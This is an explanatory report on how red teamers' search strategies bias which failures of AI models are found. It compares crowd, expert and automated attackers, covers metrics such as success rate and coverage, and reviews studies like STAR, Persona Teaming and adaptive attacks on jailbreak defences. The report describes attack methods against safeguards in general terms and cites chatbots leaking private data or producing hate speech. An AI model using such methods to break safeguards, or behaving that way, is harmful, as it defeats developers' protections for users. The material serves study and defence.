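# How red teamers' search strategies bias which AI model failures are found

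## What red teaming is and how a search can miss failures

Red teaming means deliberately probing an AI model to make it produce harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Developers do it to find a model's failures before the public or an attacker does. Regulators, government institutes and outside researchers do it too, partly to check the developers' work. The term came to AI from computer security, where a red team plays an intruder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over a hundred experts, defines red teaming as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". A red teamer is a person who does the probing, and the target model is the model under test.

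Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four stages: choosing the team and its objectives, writing attacks and sending them to the model, judging the responses, and acting on the results. Ofcom works through an invented case in which a social media service popular with children wants to add a chatbot. The service brings in a specialist in child safety and eating disorders. The team imagines several kinds of child who might use the chatbot, writes attacks to match, uses a language model to generate 10,000 variations, and counts the harmful responses with automatic classifiers. The exercise would take an estimated 143 person-days. The service would learn a good deal about how its chatbot handles eating disorders but nothing about how it handles fraud, because the team didn't test for it.

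Types of red teaming differ in who or what writes the attacks. In crowd red teaming, the writers are crowdworkers, people who take short paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no specialist training. In expert red teaming, they are specialists in a field such as medicine, law or software security. In automated red teaming, a program writes the attacks. The program is often an AI model, called an attacker model, and a second model may judge the responses. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a current attacker model, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. Red teams often combine these methods. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes exercises in which people write the first attacks and a model produces more of the same kind.

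A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions that testers put to every model in the same form. Ofcom describes one from the industry group ML Commons that has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because the questions never change, a difference between two models' scores comes from the models or from whoever marks the answers. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write from experience on Microsoft's red team that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already described, while red teaming takes far more human effort and can find new ones. For example, red teamers testing the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then built an automatic test for this problem.

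Because of that freedom, a red team's results depend on the search as well as on the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome can change with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run, and whether the target model can use tools. They also warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They support this with a 2023 study of neural networks in which bugs often escaped detection. That is limited evidence for a general warning, but simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

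### Success rate, diversity and coverage

A failure type is a class of failures that share a cause or a harm, so finding one failure tells you about the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that usually refused illegal requests sent as text but often complied when they were sent inside an image. This is one failure type, and a hundred more such images would confirm it but add little. A model's failure space is the set of all its failure types, found or not, and coverage is the share of that space a search has found.

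Red teams usually publish an attack success rate, which has two meanings. Ofcom counts per attempt, as the share of all prompts that produce the harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that research papers mostly count per goal, for example as the share of forbidden requests that the attacker gets the model to fulfil. Papers differ in how many tries they allow at each goal, which can greatly change the rate. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that the model grants one time in a hundred therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

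The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which the inventors of one attack method reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals, against 31% for a rival. They had drawn 392 responses per goal for their own method and one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. With the randomness of the model's responses turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges (the people or models that decide whether a response counts as a failure), so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone clearly produces many failures.

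Neither the number of successful attempts nor the success rate measures how many types of failure a search has found. Suppose a target model has ten failure types. It fails on 90% of the attempts aimed at the easiest type and on 20% of those aimed at each of the other nine. A red team that aims 100 attempts at the easiest type can expect 90 successes, a 90% success rate, but it covers only 10% of the failure types. A second team that aims ten attempts at each type can expect only 27 successes, but on average it will find about nine of the ten types.

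Attack diversity, meaning how much attacks differ from one another, is a more relevant measure. Researchers usually measure it by the distance between the attacks' texts or by the number of strategies in use. A method can score high on diversity and rarely succeed, or the reverse. *OpenRT* (2026), which presents an open-source collection of attack methods, reports that one method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, compared with 0.820 for the most varied method. It also reports a highly varied method that succeeded only 11% of the time. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, on research from 2024, similarly reported that attacker models at the time often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work.

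Diversity describes the attacks, and a thousand rewordings of one trick may differ widely as texts but exploit the same weakness. *ASPIRE* (2026), which concerns an automated search for weaknesses in AI agents, measures how evenly successful attacks are spread across classes of failure. Its score is the entropy −Σ p_k ln p_k divided by ln K, where p_k is the share of successful attacks in class k and K is the number of classes. The score is 1 when the search finds every class equally often and 0 when it finds only one. If 90% of successes fall in one of ten classes and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the score is about 0.24 even though the search found every class. A low score can therefore mean a lopsided search rather than an incomplete one. A second index, 1 − Σ p_k², gives most weight to the most common classes and shows whether a few easy ones are using up the search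 budget.

Both indices require a list of classes, and they leave out any failure type that isn't on it. Coverage has the same problem because nobody knows the size of the whole failure space. Statistical methods exist for estimating the unseen part, but they also rely on assumptions.

### The arithmetic of a search

Take one failure type and one attempt. For the search to find that failure type, the red teamer has to try something relevant to it; call the chance of this a. The target model then has to fail, with chance f. Finally someone has to recognise the failure and report it, with chance r. The chance that one attempt does all of this is afr, and over n independent attempts the chance of finding the failure type at least once is

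1 − (1 − afr)^n

This is the formula for repeated tries again, with p split into its parts.

If one attempt in twenty is relevant (a = 0.05), the model fails on a fifth of those (f = 0.2), and half of the failures get reported (r = 0.5), then afr is 0.005, and 100 attempts have about a 39% chance of finding the failure type. If only one attempt in two thousand is relevant (a = 0.0005) and f and r stay the same, the chance drops to about 0.5%. The model still fails on a fifth of relevant attempts, but the red team makes far fewer of them.

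More attempts can make up for a low value of a. To have a 95% chance of finding the failure type, the first search needs about 600 attempts and the second about 60,000. As long as afr is small, the chance depends on the product of all four quantities, so a hundredfold drop in a requires a hundredfold rise in n.

The formula is also somewhat optimistic because attempts are not independent. People with similar training think of similar things. Suppose a still averages 0.05, but is 0.1 for everyone in half of all red teams and 0 for everyone in the other half, because the idea never occurs to them. The chance of finding the failure in 100 attempts is then about 32% instead of 39%, and the teams where a is 0 will never find it.

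Of the three chances, f depends mainly on the target model, and it is the one the developer wants to learn about. It also depends somewhat on the search, since a clumsy attempt at the right thing may not trigger a failure that a skilled one would. The other quantities, a, r and n, depend largely on whoever designs and carries out the search.

Red teamers' instructions and incentives affect *a*, as their backgrounds do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found very little uniformity. Some asked for no particular expertise, while others asked for licensed professionals. Incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to help AI safety. Some instructions invited any harmful behaviour, and others named a single risk area. Feffer and colleagues conclude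 that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery". In this report's terms, this means that the organisers set much of *a* before testing starts.

Training influences which failures an attacker model looks for, as background and pay do for people. *AutoPI* (2026), on automated attacks against AI agents, points out that a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what already worked. It then tries every other failure type less often, even as its success rate keeps rising. The paper recommends reporting coverage alongside success rate. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) similarly recommends tracking the distribution of attacks.

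The judge affects r. In an Ofcom study of hate speech classifiers, one popular tool misclassified 87% of the true hate speech in a test set. If such a tool were the judge in the first search above, r would fall from 0.5 to 0.13, and the chance of finding the failure type would fall from 39% to 12%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models judge hate speech well but are less reliable in specialised domains such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they had to ask experts. Pay and scoring rules affect r as well as a, because a red teamer who earns nothing for a certain kind of finding has little reason to write it up.

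Judges can also count harmless responses as failures. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be the judge's hit rate times α plus its false alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

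The remaining factor is n, the number of attempts. The exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and a red teamer who stops early, out of tiredness or because one success seemed enough, lowers n further. Automation easily raises n, but it doesn't help find a failure type that the attacker model never tries, because a is then zero and so is the chance of a find, however large n is.

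Even a large test covers far fewer queries than a deployed model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries. With a billion queries a day, users would encounter it about 1,000 times daily.

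## Four views on who or what should do the searching

A developer with a fixed red-teaming budget could spend it on people with varied backgrounds, a few highly skilled attackers, or computing power for an attacker model. Each option has advocates, and a fourth group of researchers doubts that any of them can show a model to be safe. Most of these people would accept a mixture in practice, but they disagree about the purpose of the search and what a red team is likely to miss.

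### Varied people

A red teamer can only report a harm that they recognise, and people recognise some harms more easily if they have lived with them. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, draw this lesson from social media. Platforms at first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge which posts were harmful, which they often did by gut feeling. These employees didn't resemble the platforms' worldwide users, and the companies often underestimated harms to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research, warn that AI companies could repeat the mistake.

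Bringing in outsiders helps only if they think of different things. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abusive users and content.

In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a research workshop proposal, Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) also ask how organisations select red teamers and what blind spots result. The organisers include the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the researcher who leads red teaming at OpenAI, so some insiders share the worry. One of their examples is Google's image recognition system, which in 2015 labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. The example suits their argument, but it doesn't show that a more varied team was necessary, because any tester who tried enough photographs of Black people could have caught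 the fault.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) makes the stronger claim that lived experience is itself a form of expertise. On this account, an in-group red teamer (a member of the group affected by the tested harm) can notice subtle stereotypes that a uniform team of outsiders would miss.

Other advocates care as much about who defines a failure as about who finds it. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. One organiser of a public competition told them that a broad range of people needs to define safety and keep redefining it. As an example of a contested failure, they cite the pictures of multiracial German soldiers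 from the Nazi era that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024. Google had been trying to stop the model from showing, for example, only white men as chief executives. Google agreed that these pictures were wrong, but the public went on arguing about when a model should correct for historical bias. Singh and colleagues also object that the public can usually test a system only after a company has built it, and they ask whether public red-teaming events protect the public or merely use it as a resource.

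Red teaming can harm the people who do it, because they may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming inside organisations, found that the work falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. This complicates the case for varied teams, because recruiting more in-group red teamers gives more of the work to people whom the harm already affects. Protecting red teamers can also change the search. One safeguard that Gillespie and colleagues list is letting them avoid topics that upset them, but then somebody else has to cover those topics.

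So far the case rests largely on analogy and interviews. Gillespie and colleagues say that their essay reports no empirical study. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). They criticize most research for concentrating on benchmarks and success rates and neglecting how people define and create the test data.

### Skilled attackers

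Security researchers judge a safeguard by its performance against the best attacker, because even if most people would fail to get past it, one person who succeeds can reuse the method or share it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. The authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions.

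One view is that defences should be tested against an attacker who knows how they work, changes tactics to suit them and has plenty of computing power. Cryptographers make the same assumption about attackers, so that a test measures the strength of the defence instead of the ignorance of the attacker. Many developers of defences for language models used much easier tests, either reusing a fixed set of old attacks or running a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it.

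Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. They succeeded on more than 90% of the goals for most of the defences, which suggests that the original figures were low mostly because the original attacks were weak. In one set of tests on AI agents, ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

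This standard makes skill more important than numbers. Nasr and colleagues remark that "not all humans are equally strong", yet they also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Using a crowd is consistent with that remark if the purpose is to find its strongest members. If one person in a hundred can break a given defence, a random group of ten has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 500 has more than a 99% chance. An organiser who already knows who the strong attackers are could hire one instead of recruiting a crowd.

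It is less clear whether the strongest attacker will be a person. For image classifiers, researchers found long ago that simple, cheap programs beat any human attacker. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated attacks on language models were still slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely did better. Advocates of automation expect this to change, and some think it already has.

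### Automated search

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) open *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with Tay because they think such oversights are likely when testing relies on human effort and imagination. Paying people to write tests is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. They instead had one language model write the tests for another.

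The target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot replied, and a classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. In the simplest version, the second copy wrote 500,000 questions in response to a one-line instruction, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, 18,444 in all. The comparison set had 2,598 opening questions, written by paid human adversaries for an earlier project. The basic argument for automation is that a larger set of questions is more likely to expose a rare failure. If one question in 100,000 triggers a certain failure, 2,598 independent questions have about a 2.6% chance of including one that does, and 500,000 have about a 99.3% chance.

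Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier judged a reply offensive. To stop it from repeating one successful question for ever, they added a penalty for drifting away from the model's original way of writing. The quantity that training tried to minimise was

α × (drift from the original model) + (1 − α) × (loss from failing to provoke offensive replies)

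where α is a number between 0 and 1. A lower α allows more drift. At α = 0.3, more than 40% of attempts succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of the paid adversaries.

The machine's questions were also offensive less often. The rate was 2.3% in the simplest automated version and at most 19% after reinforcement learning, compared with 36% for the human questions. Perez and colleagues infer that people and machines concentrate on different failures. The percentages show only that the questions differed, and different questions could still expose the same weaknesses. With other instructions, though, the attacker model also found different kinds of harm. The chatbot repeated private training data, gave out real people's phone numbers as its own, and spoke more offensively about some groups than others.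 A new instruction usually took only a few minutes to write.

Perez and colleagues noted that an attacker model will neglect some topics because it learns from human text, and that a biased classifier will miss some failures. They recommended using the method in addition to manual testing.

Since then, arguments for automation have gone further. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual testing as slow, costly, inconsistent and prone to missing some kinds of attack. OpenAI says in a post on protecting its Atlas browser that an attacker built from a leading model improves whenever that model does, which isn't true of human red teamers.

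OpenAI trained its 2026 attacker model, GPT‑Red, against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT‑Red was rewarded for causing genuine failures, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting attacks while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find new attacks. In a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, it broke GPT‑5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI had specified those scenarios in advance, so the success rate measures the strength of GPT‑Red's attacks more than the breadth of failures it can find. An early version also discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls novel, which is good evidence that an attacker model can now do more than repeat known attacks. OpenAI still uses human and outside red teamers.

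People also still choose the goals. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a tool from their own company, Dreadnode, that picks from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes up the results. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours and lets the operator concentrate on what to probe. If the operator never thinks of a certain harm, the tool will not search for it. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that automation will ever fully replace human judgement here and worry that it will make the remaining human work harder to see.

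### Limited evidence

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly documented exercises and 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is or what a team should report. Each exercise covered only some of the possible risks, and the choice of team and resources helped determine which ones. Crowdworkers and visitors to a public event had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with risks where they could easily get harmful responses. Experts had more time and explored other risks in more detail; two developers mentioned six or seven months of testing. When models did the red teaming, the classifiers detected only the kinds of offence in their training data.

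All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold its model. Public reports on only three of them gave specific examples of what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues fear that red teaming could become rubber-stamping, where a developer announces that it tested a model but doesn't say what it found or fixed. They write that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

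They had to rely on public documents, which may leave out some of what the developers did. They still want to keep red teaming because in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They offer organisers questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including questions about the team's likely blind spots and the participants' incentives. They also want reports to name the important risks that a team knowingly left untested.

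A red-teaming exercise can be large and still narrow. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe one held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large security conference. More than 2,200 people tested models from eight developers, in 50-minute slots, on 21 challenges. Participants completed one of these, making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, more than a thousand times. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful. The organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, which, as Friedler and colleagues point out, meant that participants could not discover anything nobody had thought of. Some participants said that this wasn't red teaming at all.

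Fixed challenges do have an advantage. Friedler and colleagues say that red teaming works best when everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a flaw. A leaked card number is easy to judge, but people argue about whether treatment is "unfair". A precise challenge therefore makes people more likely to recognise a failure but narrows what they try, while an open invitation does the opposite. In either case, Friedler and colleagues say, the results can't serve as a seal of approval, because they cover only the tests the red team ran.

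Chouldechova and colleagues extend this criticism to numbers. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which has a clear meaning only if the researchers specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have and what resources the attacker can use. They liken comparing rates defined in different ways to calling a new drug better because more patients survived for two years on it than survived for three years on the old one. The comparison of 392 tries per goal with a single try had the same fault. Researchers can avoid it by matching the exercises and checking the judges, but many published comparisons don't.

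### One break or a range of failures

Part of this dispute is about goals, and no experiment will settle that part. Nasr and colleagues test the claim that a defence is robust. One successful attack refutes the claim that nothing can get through. Refuting the weaker claim that attacks rarely get through takes a high success rate, which they also achieved. Neither refutation depends on how many other kinds of attack might work. But a developer who wants to know what harm a chatbot might do to its users needs to know the range of failures.

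The two goals call for different searches. Suppose that an attempt aimed at failure type i finds it with probability p_i, that there are K types, and that a team makes n_i attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break is

1 − Π (1 − p_i)^(n_i)

where Π means multiplying over all the types. The expected coverage is

(1/K) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^(n_i)]

A team that wants only one break should aim every attempt at the failure type with the highest p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but a team that wants coverage should soon move on, because each further attempt at the same type is less likely to find anything new. Suppose the easiest type has p = 0.5 and all the others have p = 0.1. After three attempts at the easiest type, a fourth adds only 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625 to the expected number of types found, while a first attempt at any other type adds 0.1.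 Real teams don't know these probabilities in advance, but they can notice when they keep finding the same type of failure.

Whom to hire also depends on the goal. Suppose one expert can find failure types 1 to 6, another can find types 1 to 5, and a much weaker red teamer can find only type 9. The first expert is enough if the goal is one successful attack, but if the goal is coverage, the second expert adds no new types and the weaker red teamer adds one. Advocates of skilled attackers and advocates of varied teams may therefore both be right about the goal they have in mind. An attacker model can serve either goal, depending on its training. Perez and colleagues traded success against variety by changing α.

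*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues against making the search for breaks the goal of red teaming, which it describes as a joint effort by technical and other staff to improve a product. This is sensible advice for a developer deciding what to fix, but less useful to a customer who needs to know whether a defence will stop a determined attacker.

Anyone who seeks coverage also has to decide which failures to look for. Feffer and colleagues separate risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, from risks they think everyone would condemn, such as leaks of private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, 19 only with agreed ones, 14 with both and two with neither. Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong because it takes attention away from behaviour that is unacceptable in any setting. Advocates of varied teams could instead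 conclude that it matters a great deal who judges the harms, since most of the research concerns harms that people dispute.

### What evidence could settle

The remaining disagreements are factual. Advocates of varied teams predict that people from different backgrounds, given the same instructions and time, will find different failures. If they find the same ones, varied teams might still be fairer and the right people to define harm, but they wouldn't improve coverage. If the prediction is correct, it would be a problem for any developer that relies on a uniform group of experts, however skilled.

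The instructions red teamers receive might matter more than their backgrounds. If so, an organiser could widen a search just by rewriting the brief, or narrow it without noticing. Feffer and colleagues examined this in 2026 with controlled simulations. Pay, prizes and the decision to stop could also lead two equally able teams to report different failures in the same model.

Whether machines should replace people in the search depends on how much the failures they find overlap. Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search algorithm in 2025, and OpenAI compared people with GPT‑Red in 2026, but a higher success rate for one side doesn't show whether the other found failures it missed. If machines find everything people find and more, there is little reason to pay people to search, though they may still be needed as judges. If each side finds failures the other misses, dropping the weaker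 one would reduce coverage.

Finally, it may be possible to estimate how many types of failure a search has missed. Perez and colleagues claimed only that a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk on the kinds of input it tried. A reliable estimate of how many failure types remain on other kinds of input would answer much of the sceptics' complaint.

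## Does a red teamer's background change which failures are found?

A red teamer's background may affect both what they try and what they recognise as a failure. For example, a nurse is more likely than a programmer to ask a chatbot about drug doses, and a programmer who does ask may not notice that the answer is dangerous. In the formula for the chance of finding a failure type, 1 − (1 − afr)^n, what they try affects a and what they recognise affects r.

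If red teamers' backgrounds only affect which failures they recognize, a developer can keep its current red teamers and send their transcripts to better-informed judges. But if background affects what they try, new judges won't help, because the transcripts won't include the prompts that would have revealed the failures.

In most exercises the same person writes the attack and judges the response, which makes it hard to separate how background affects each task. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave the two tasks to different people and varied the backgrounds of both groups.

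### Attackers inside and outside the group

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. For each conversation, a program chose a rule for the red teamer to break, how hard to push, and an everyday use to imitate, such as looking for information. The red teamer chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the program also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or a combination such as Black women. Members of each group were meant to make half of the attacks on it, and other people the rest. Red teamers were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

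In-group red teamers were not significantly better at getting the chatbot to break rules. They got it to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for out-group red teamers (p = 0.30). When breaking any rule counted as a success, the in-group succeeded in 41% of conversations and the out-group in 35% (p = 0.10).

This doesn't rule out a modest effect. For the assigned rule, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-values runs from about 9 points in the out-group's favour to about 3 in the in-group's. For any rule, it runs from about 1 point in the out-group's favour to about 13 in the in-group's. The figures for any rule may also partly reflect how well red teamers recognise breaches, because the annotators rated only the assigned rule and the red teamers themselves reported breaches of the others.

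The instructions also determined much of what the red teamers tried. Two people with the same assignment attacked the same rule and the same group, so their backgrounds could influence only the topic and the wording. Without assignments, they might have chosen different groups or harms. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better, but they compared how often the attacks worked, not which stereotypes the attacks elicited.

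The result is still useful to an organiser who can't recruit from every group, because outsiders with a clear assignment got the chatbot to break the rule about as often as members did. Weidinger and colleagues themselves recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they had planned. Assigning the groups systematically also exposed a pattern that a less orderly search could easily have missed. The chatbot's failure rate didn't differ significantly by race alone or by gender alone, but it was higher for some combinations than the two separate effects would predict. For example, the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

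### Judges inside and outside the group

Background had a clearer effect on judging. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict. Annotators normally belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers also deliberately collected ratings from people outside it. Of the relevant conversations, 59% had only in-group annotators, 24% had only out-group annotators and 17% had both.

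In-group annotators judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group annotators (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference (p = 0.37). So the evidence that group membership affects annotators' judgments comes mainly from hate speech.

The combined figures are less reliable. In the paper's text, in-group annotators saw a violation in 45% of cases and out-group annotators in 30%, but the out-group figure in its tables is 39% and 38%. Those figures also look wrong, because a combined rate should lie between the two rates it combines, and both are at least 40%. The gap for hate speech is nine or ten points in both tables, so that result doesn't depend on the error.

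More reports of harm don't necessarily mean better detection, because there was no answer key to check them against. The annotators' written explanations suggest that in-group and out-group annotators also applied different standards. In-group annotators more often objected when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or offered a "positive" stereotype. Out-group annotators more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced statement, and were more likely to cite a refusal or a disclaimer as a reason for letting a response pass. A panel made up of only one of these groups would therefore miss some of what the other noticed.

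If the whole gap for hate speech consists of real failures that outsiders overlook, matched judges would raise r by about a fifth (50/41 ≈ 1.22). In the earlier example, this would raise the search's chance of finding a failure type from 39% to 46%. That improvement is useful, but rarely trying anything relevant is a much bigger problem for a search.

Some disagreement had little to do with identity. Agreement across all annotators was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Annotators disagreed about whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it, and about whether to blame the chatbot when the attacker had pushed it into a bad answer. Clearer instructions could settle these questions without changing the panel. Judging also took about as many hours as attacking (1,622 and 1,614), so a developer that wants matched judges has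 to budget for them.

### What different exercises talked about

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of four sets of conversations: their own, those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers, those from the 2023 public event at DEF CON, and real conversations in which users of a proprietary system had flagged its behaviour as undesirable. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each set, converted them into numerical representations of their content, and grouped these by similarity into 20 clusters. Reviewers then read and named the clusters. The table gives the number of conversations in seven of them.

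| Topic cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| Refusals and AI training | 128 | 682 | 35 | 347 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Account passwords and security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
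| Medicine and wellness | 139 | 147 | 564 | 124 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged but only 0.5% of Anthropic's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of Anthropic's conversations and 0.4% of the users'.

One way to measure the overlap between two sets is to convert each set's counts into percentages, take the smaller percentage in each cluster, and add these up. Identical distributions would score 100%. Anthropic's exercise scores 30% against the user-flagged conversations, STAR 31% and DEF CON 45%. Red teamers in all three exercises therefore spent most of their effort on a different mix of subjects from the one users complained about.

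We can't conclude from this comparison that red teamers are the wrong kind of people to find users' problems, because far more than the people differed. STAR's red teamers were instructed to target race, gender and medicine, and their conversations cluster around those topics. DEF CON's challenges involved other tasks. The target models and dates also differed. Users of the proprietary system could do things that STAR's red teamers couldn't, such as upload documents, which may explain some of the gap for image analysis and software. Users also flagged behaviour they disliked, including refusals, while the red-team sets contain attempts to cause trouble, whether or not they worked.

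The clusters are also imprecise. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the representations may reflect differences in writing style between models, or between users and red teamers, as well as differences in subject. They acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running an experiment that varied only one factor.

### Simulated identities

Researchers can change an attacker model's persona while keeping the target, starting prompts and judge the same, which makes such an experiment much easier. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Persona Teaming* with RainbowPlus, an existing attack program. RainbowPlus rewrites harmful requests from a list, each time combining a category of risk with a style of attack. Deng and colleagues added a description of a person to the rewriting instructions.

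The study used four handwritten personas. A political strategist and a historical revisionist represented expert red teamers, while a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor represented ordinary users. In another version, a model invented a new persona for a prompt, scored how well it suited that prompt, and kept it if it scored at least as well as the current one. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge. Each version made 2,000 attempts.

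In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. In the table, success is the share of attempts that drew an unsafe response. The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success, 2025 (one target) | Mean success, 2026 (six targets) | Mean diversity, 2026 |
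|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The expert personas raised the success rate in both studies. The two fixed ordinary-user personas helped slightly in the 2025 study, but across six targets they did worse than using no persona. They were effective against smaller models and less so against more robust ones. Only the invented expert personas clearly improved both success and diversity.

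Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's age, family and daily routine make the prompts more varied, while a stated motive makes them more effective. This is a reasonable guess from limited evidence, as there were only two handwritten personas of each kind. The most successful of these, the historical revisionist, also introduced a known attack technique that RainbowPlus already used in another form, so its success may be due more to that technique than to the persona's identity.

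The studies show that a described identity changes an attacker model's prompts. They measured success and variety of wording but didn't count how many types of failure each persona exposed, so they don't show that personas improve coverage.

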